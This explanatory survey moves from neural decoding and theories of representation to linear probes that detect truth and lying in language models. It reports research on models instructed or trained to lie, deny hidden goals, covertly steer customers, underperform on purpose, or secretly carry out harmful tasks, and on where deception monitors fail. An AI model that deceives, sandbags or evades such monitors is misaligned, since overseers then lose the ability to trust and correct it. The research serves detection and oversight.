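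The tests are hard to carry out in full. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention should affect every successful probe that the later layers might plausibly resemble, without altering any other property. Researchers can only approximate this, and amnesic probing, for example, may alter other properties. Harding therefore treats representation as a matter of degree. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

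*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops the requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, if exploiting that information enables behaviour related to the feature that holds up when conditions change, and if the state helps to cause this behaviour. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C in all weather would probably have such a state.

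Yetman argues that errors need not lead to failure. A map of Toronto might show the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly, and a driver who stayed on the highways would do as well as one with a perfect map. The example shows that success is a poor test of a representation's accuracy, but it does not show that a representation could be incapable of error, since the map is wrong about the side streets whether or not anyone drives there. The example is also a problem for Harding's test, which would miss these errors because correcting them would not improve highway driving.

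Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a language model's internal state works like a belief. They look for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Their four criteria are all matters of degree, and none is enough alone:

| Criterion | What it requires | What could meet it without being a belief |
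|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded answers are mostly true where the model should know the truth | A signal for "true and easy to check online" |
| Coherence | The answers are logically consistent and survive rephrasing | A signal for "true in some imaginary world" |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | A signal for "most people believe this" |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write, in the way it would rely on a belief | A signal for the answer the user wants, if it has similar effects |

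Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not mark both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true. Use is difficult to test because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceptive one could both rely on the belief that Paris is in France, yet give opposite answers.

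Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy criterion to Harding's information criterion, and their use criterion to her use criterion. They consider a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark a sentence incorrectly. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no counterpart in Harding's account.

Uniformity is the least convincing as a condition for having beliefs. If a model tracked truth in one way for cities and another for numbers, its answers might still depend on both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, and defend uniformity on practical grounds. Without it, a probe trained on questions with known answers would reveal little about what the model believes on other subjects. (The next section covers how well truth probes meet these standards.)

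### Whether the word is needed

A sceptic might object that much of this effort goes into defining a word. Researchers who know what information some activity carries, and how changing that activity affects behaviour, can predict what the system will do without calling anything a representation. The word is also used loosely. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that, for neural networks, "representation" has come to cover any causal step between input and output.

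Dropping the word "represents" from descriptions of most decoding experiments would lose little and prevent some confusion. The idea is harder to avoid when a system makes a mistake. The monkey's neural activity does not carry the information, in Dretske's sense, that its hand is at 7 cm, because the hand is not there. To explain the reach, we have to say that the activity normally occurs when the hand is at 7 cm, and that the rest of the brain responds as if the hand were there now. A sceptic can say this without using the word, but this description is close to what the word means.

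Another reason to keep the idea, according to Yetman, is that it lets one explanation cover many situations. A squirrel may reach a bird feeder by climbing, jumping or running along a wire. Its muscles move differently each time, but a representation of the feeder's location can help explain all three.

### What decoding leaves out of a theory of cognition

Theories of cognition are meant to explain processes such as deciding or feeling pain, as well as what information the brain carries. In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf distinguishes two ways of inferring such a process from brain activity. A predictive inference is only that the activity indicates the process, while a functional inference is that it does so because it carries the process out. A blood test can reveal diabetes by measuring one of its effects, and a decoder may likewise detect a process through its effects.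 Wager and colleagues, for example, used fMRI to distinguish painful from merely warm stimuli with 93% sensitivity and specificity, but this accuracy does not show which of the areas involved produce the feeling of pain.

Weiskopf finds that many studies make the stronger assumption that two tasks must involve different cognitive processes if a decoder can tell apart the activity they produce. The usual argument is that any difference in cognition must show up as a difference in the brain. But the assumption needs the converse, that any decodable difference in the brain reflects a difference in cognitive process. The converse is false, because any two different images produce different activity.

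Decoders also pick up activity that has little to do with the process of interest. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf cites a study that decoded signals related to reinforcement from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major part of the brain. If two tasks require different hand movements, a decoder may be able to tell them apart using motor cortex activity alone, even if the researcher is interested in memory.

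Choosing the most accurate decoder may make its weights harder to interpret. In a study by Rasmussen and colleagues, changing one setting lowered accuracy from about 72% to 50%, but raised the correlation between weights across repeated fits from 0 to 0.5. The weights indicating which areas mattered were therefore least consistent when the decoder was most accurate.

Weiskopf's most general objection, that decoders do not track causes, agrees with the rules for causal inference described earlier. The role of brain activity may be unclear even when it comes before what a decoder predicts. Soon and colleagues predicted with 59% accuracy whether people would add or subtract two numbers, using activity from four seconds before the participants reported being aware of their decision. The researchers interpreted this activity as an unconscious intention, but it could also have been a slight leaning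 that made one choice more likely without being a decision.

Weiskopf accepts that prediction may be all that a diagnosis or a brain-computer interface requires. The concern is that tools designed for prediction will lead neuroscientists to stop looking for explanations. In the grasping experiments, a decoder of hand posture could reach the same R² whether the neurons control the hand's shape or receive information about it, but a theory of how the brain controls the hand has to distinguish the two.

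## Probes for truth and deception in language models

A language model sometimes gives a false answer to a question that it answers correctly in other circumstances. Developers would like to catch such answers, and trying to do so with a probe takes little extra compute, because the probe uses activations the model has already produced. If the probe catches these answers reliably, it may not matter to developers what it responds to. But researchers also use these probes to support claims about what a model believes, and those claims depend heavily on what the probe responds to.

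### How to make a truth probe

The researcher collects statements labelled as true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and runs the model on each. For every statement, the researcher records the activations at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word), usually the last. The final step is to fit a direction that separates the two groups. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, use the standard method, logistic regression:

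P("True") = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probability is 50% when w · h + b is 0 and 88% when it is 2. The weights w are the probe's direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the direction.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one subject, such as the locations of cities, often worked on others, such as Spanish vocabulary. They could also make a model treat false statements as true by changing its activations along a probe's direction.

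Negation soon exposed a weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers whose criteria for belief appeared in the previous section, found that earlier truth probes failed to generalise from plain statements to statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure in 2024 with a simple model of the activations:

activation = average for the topic + t × g + t × p × q

In this formula, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and g and q are directions. The product t × p is 1 for both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is not in Japan". The direction q therefore tracks whether the city is in the named country, and only g tracks whether the statement is true.

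Suppose g and q are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction g + q. Relative to the topic's average, it gives true plain statements a score of 1 + 4 = 5 and false ones −5. But it gives true negated statements 1 − 4 = −3 and false ones 3, so it misclassifies every negated statement. Training on both plain and negated statements cancels q and leaves g. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

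A probe can also perform worse when its test data is in a different format from its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on bare statements and another on the same statements presented as a chatbot's replies. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, for which guessing gives 0.5. On a set of chatbot answers, the first probe scored 0.63 and the second 0.90.

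### What else differs between true and false answers

A statement that a model treats as true usually has other properties too. It is more probable as text than a false one, most people believe it, and the model is about to endorse it, as its instructions normally require. A probe could rely on any of these properties instead, and as with the earlier confounds, measuring selectivity would not reveal this.

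Researchers can separate a statement's truth from the answer a model is about to give only when the model answers falsely. Long and colleagues asked language models to judge statements as "True" or "False" after an instruction to be honest, to be deceptive, or neither. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answered correctly 97% of the time when told to be honest and 10% when told to deceive. Probes predicted the instructed answer well in all three conditions. Long and colleagues conclude that the model retains information about the facts and reverses the answer in later layers.

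Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, so their results don't show whether the probes read the truth of a statement or the answer the model was instructed to give. Under a single instruction, the truth of the statement determines the instructed answer, and a probe can succeed by reading either one. Training a probe on honest answers and testing it on deceptive ones would distinguish the two. The probe will still rank true statements higher if it tracks truth, but its ranking will reverse if it tracks the answer.

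In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu rewarded the model for playing well until it lied to the rival on every test trial. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still linearly decodable. The first probe scored low because its outputs followed the model's answer, which was the reverse of the bit on rival trials, and not because the model had stopped representing the bit.

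The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but a shortage of data would not produce an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The second probe also could not have relied on the answer and the listener alone, because no linear probe can compute the bit, which is their exclusive-or. However, the prompt stated the bit, and the probe may have read a copy of it. The result is therefore about what remains decodable, and Jayabahu makes no claim about belief.

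Testing a probe on more honest answers would not show which kind it is. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested together several properties other than truth that a probe might detect. In the first version of their experiment, three language models answered questions both as the ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician or an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. The instructions alone were enough to identify the false answers. In the second version, they placed both the true and the false answer after the character's instructions, so the instructions no longer indicated which was false.

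Three further tests each set truth against one other property:

- **Likelihood:** examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer likelier than the right one.
- **Character's belief:** the instructions describe someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but do not tell the model to express it.
- **Obedience:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]", so only the false one follows the instruction.

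The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes.

| Probe's training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Statements as chatbot replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
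| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| New probe, including orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third row is the easiest to explain because the two classes in that probe's training data contained the same facts and differed only in the instruction. The probe did well when the instructions revealed the answer and fell below chance when they did not, as expected of a probe that detects instructions. All the earlier probes in the table usually ranked a false answer that followed the instruction above a true answer that did not.

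The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because its training data included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. Its 0.98 on the characters with identical instructions is better evidence, because it had not trained on any of the characters. A probe can pass the other three tests and still fail this one. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the characters with identical instructions, so it must have responded to some property other than lying.

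These scores also depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say. If "true" instead meant true according to the astronomer, a probe that followed the astronomer's view would be working correctly.

None of the three tests separates truth from common belief. A test that did would need to use popular misconceptions that the model correctly identifies as false, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains.

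### Formats and prompts

The two classes may also come from different sources, as in the contamination tests, and a probe can then tell them apart by style. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using probes that distinguished three kinds of reasoning, each represented by a different set of exam questions. The probes were 100% accurate. They then removed from the activations whatever they could predict linearly from the question set, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and the probes' accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance.

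The experiment cannot establish the paper's conclusion that format explains the entire separation, because each question set contained only one kind of reasoning. Removing the average difference between question sets therefore also removes any real average difference between kinds of reasoning. The experiment does show that the original 100% result provides no evidence about reasoning. A better design would take several kinds of reasoning from each source.

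A probe's results also depend on the wording of its training prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes, like many deception probes, by contrasting two kinds of prompt, in this case prompts that announce a test and prompts that do not. Noël wrote six versions of each kind and paired them in all 36 combinations, keeping the tasks identical. Depending on the wording, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Probe directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.9995 for the same wording with different tasks.

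Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar dependence for deception, where the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They recommend choosing a probe for each type of deception. Using the best probe for each type raised the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for a single improved probe, but they picked those probes after seeing the results, which inflates the 0.108 figure. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that the gain is achievable if the type of deception is known in advance.

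### Deception probes in new settings

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the most widely copied deception probes in 2025. One was trained on true facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. Each probe averages its scores over a response's tokens and flags the response if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines both the recall (the share of lies that the probe flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of honest responses that it flags).

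They reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. With a corrected threshold, the same probe's recall on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues then compared two kinds of lying. They used 64 different prompts to tell models to lie about trivia, and they trained other models to have a secret and deny it. One of the trained models reasons privately that the user is female and writes French with feminine word endings, but says it does not know the user's gender. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

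| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The first method's drop comes partly from the threshold. Its AUROC fell only to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest responses more often than not, but a threshold chosen on ordinary conversations no longer suited the scores. Training also explains only part of the drop. When the researchers merely told a model without that training to hide the user's gender, the first method already scored 0.50, while the follow-up probe scored 0.85. The first method apparently failed on this kind of lie with or without the training, and the follow-up probe did poorly only when training had instilled it.

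A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The comparison favors that model over the probes, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the cases where the reasoning revealed the secret.

More varied training data seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations, about half of which contained a falsehood that the conversation exposed. In many, the assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it was accurate. The researchers tested the probes on AI agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful task alongside their assigned one. Performance was still improving when they used the largest training set.

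The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agents' actions. The difference was much larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where a probe on the biggest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than one of these monitors did.

However, the monitors had no access to the agent's secret instructions, while the activations could reflect them. Detecting the instructions alone would not have been enough to identify the dishonest steps, because the researchers counted the agent's steps as honest until it began the secret task. But the probe might still have detected that the agent was acting on those instructions. An agent that misbehaved without being told to would not have that signal in its activations.

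### Rare lies and false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but whether it is low enough depends on how common lies are. If b is the share of responses that are lies, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In a test where half the responses are lies, the corrected figures of 73.2% and 1% mean that 99% of alarms are real. Now suppose that a model produces a million responses, of which one in 10,000 is a lie. There are then 100 lies and 999,900 honest responses:

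| Recall | False-alarm rate | Lies flagged | Honest responses flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 96% | 1% | 96 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 73.2% | 0.01% | 73 | 100 | 42% |

Raising recall from 73.2% to 96% barely changes the result, whereas cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 makes the detector usable. Such a low false-alarm rate is hard to verify. If a probe raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest responses, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%. False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they take many steps. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and independent errors, an honest agent has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm in 100 steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be an obstacle to realistic use.

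One remedy is to check each alarm with a second, slower detector. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms in the first row and 1% of the false ones, about 66 lies and 100 honest responses remain, so 40% of the alarms are real. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated errors.

Google uses probes in Gemini, its commercial language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging scores across tokens is one likely cause. If 10 harmful tokens score 1 and the other 990 score 0, the average is only 0.01. To fix this, the researchers replaced the average with the score of the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens.

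They also tested a two-stage system, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed on 8% of cases, the system had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the estimates were imprecise. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar combination for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which makes the second check more likely to catch what the first misses. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

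These systems are built to detect misuse, and labels for misuse are easier to check than labels for lying. A person can judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, but whether a false answer is a lie depends on what information the model had.

### From detecting lies to claims about belief

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors from a "strong hope". The weak hope is that detectors help auditors find bad behaviour when used alongside other tools. A detector can do this by tracking something that merely accompanies lying, provided that the two still occur together in the cases where it is used. For example, a probe that scores answers as honest when they follow instructions might catch a model that lies against its instructions, but it would miss a model instructed to lie.

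The strong hope is to support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". A correlate is not enough for such claims, and Cooney and colleagues consider this hope well out of reach for current methods.

Truth probes only partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. They are accurate on simple facts, but they are consistent about negation only if their training data include it. They transfer better between subjects than between formats or characters. Changing a model's activations along a truth direction can change its answers. However, Tiwari and colleagues found little overlap between the features best aligned with a truth probe and the features that the model's answers were most sensitive to.

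Hollinsworth and colleagues made the best attempt to rule out correlates in the text. They used two versions of a model, each with a different hidden goal, and had both deny having the same goal. The denial is a lie only when it comes from the version that has that goal. The conversations look alike, so no detector that reads only the text could separate them, yet a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. Differences in wording, topic and format therefore can't explain the result. The probe may still have detected something other than belief, because each version had also been trained to deny its own goal, and the probe might have picked up on that practised denial.

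Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908. The researchers got 0.913 without a probe, by asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". In these cases the probe added little to what the model's own output already revealed.

One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so, but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when talking to free customers, takes on a character that does not believe it has the goal. That is possible, but the low rate could also mean that the probe failed to detect the lie.

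The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on another model, which had been trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The researchers again suspected that the model did not believe it had this goal, but this time they found other evidence. A separate tool for interpreting activations supported their view, and the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. If a missing belief could explain low scores without such evidence, no low score could ever count against the probe. Cooney and colleagues describe the difficulty as circular, since testing a lie detector requires models that are known to be lying, and establishing that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection.
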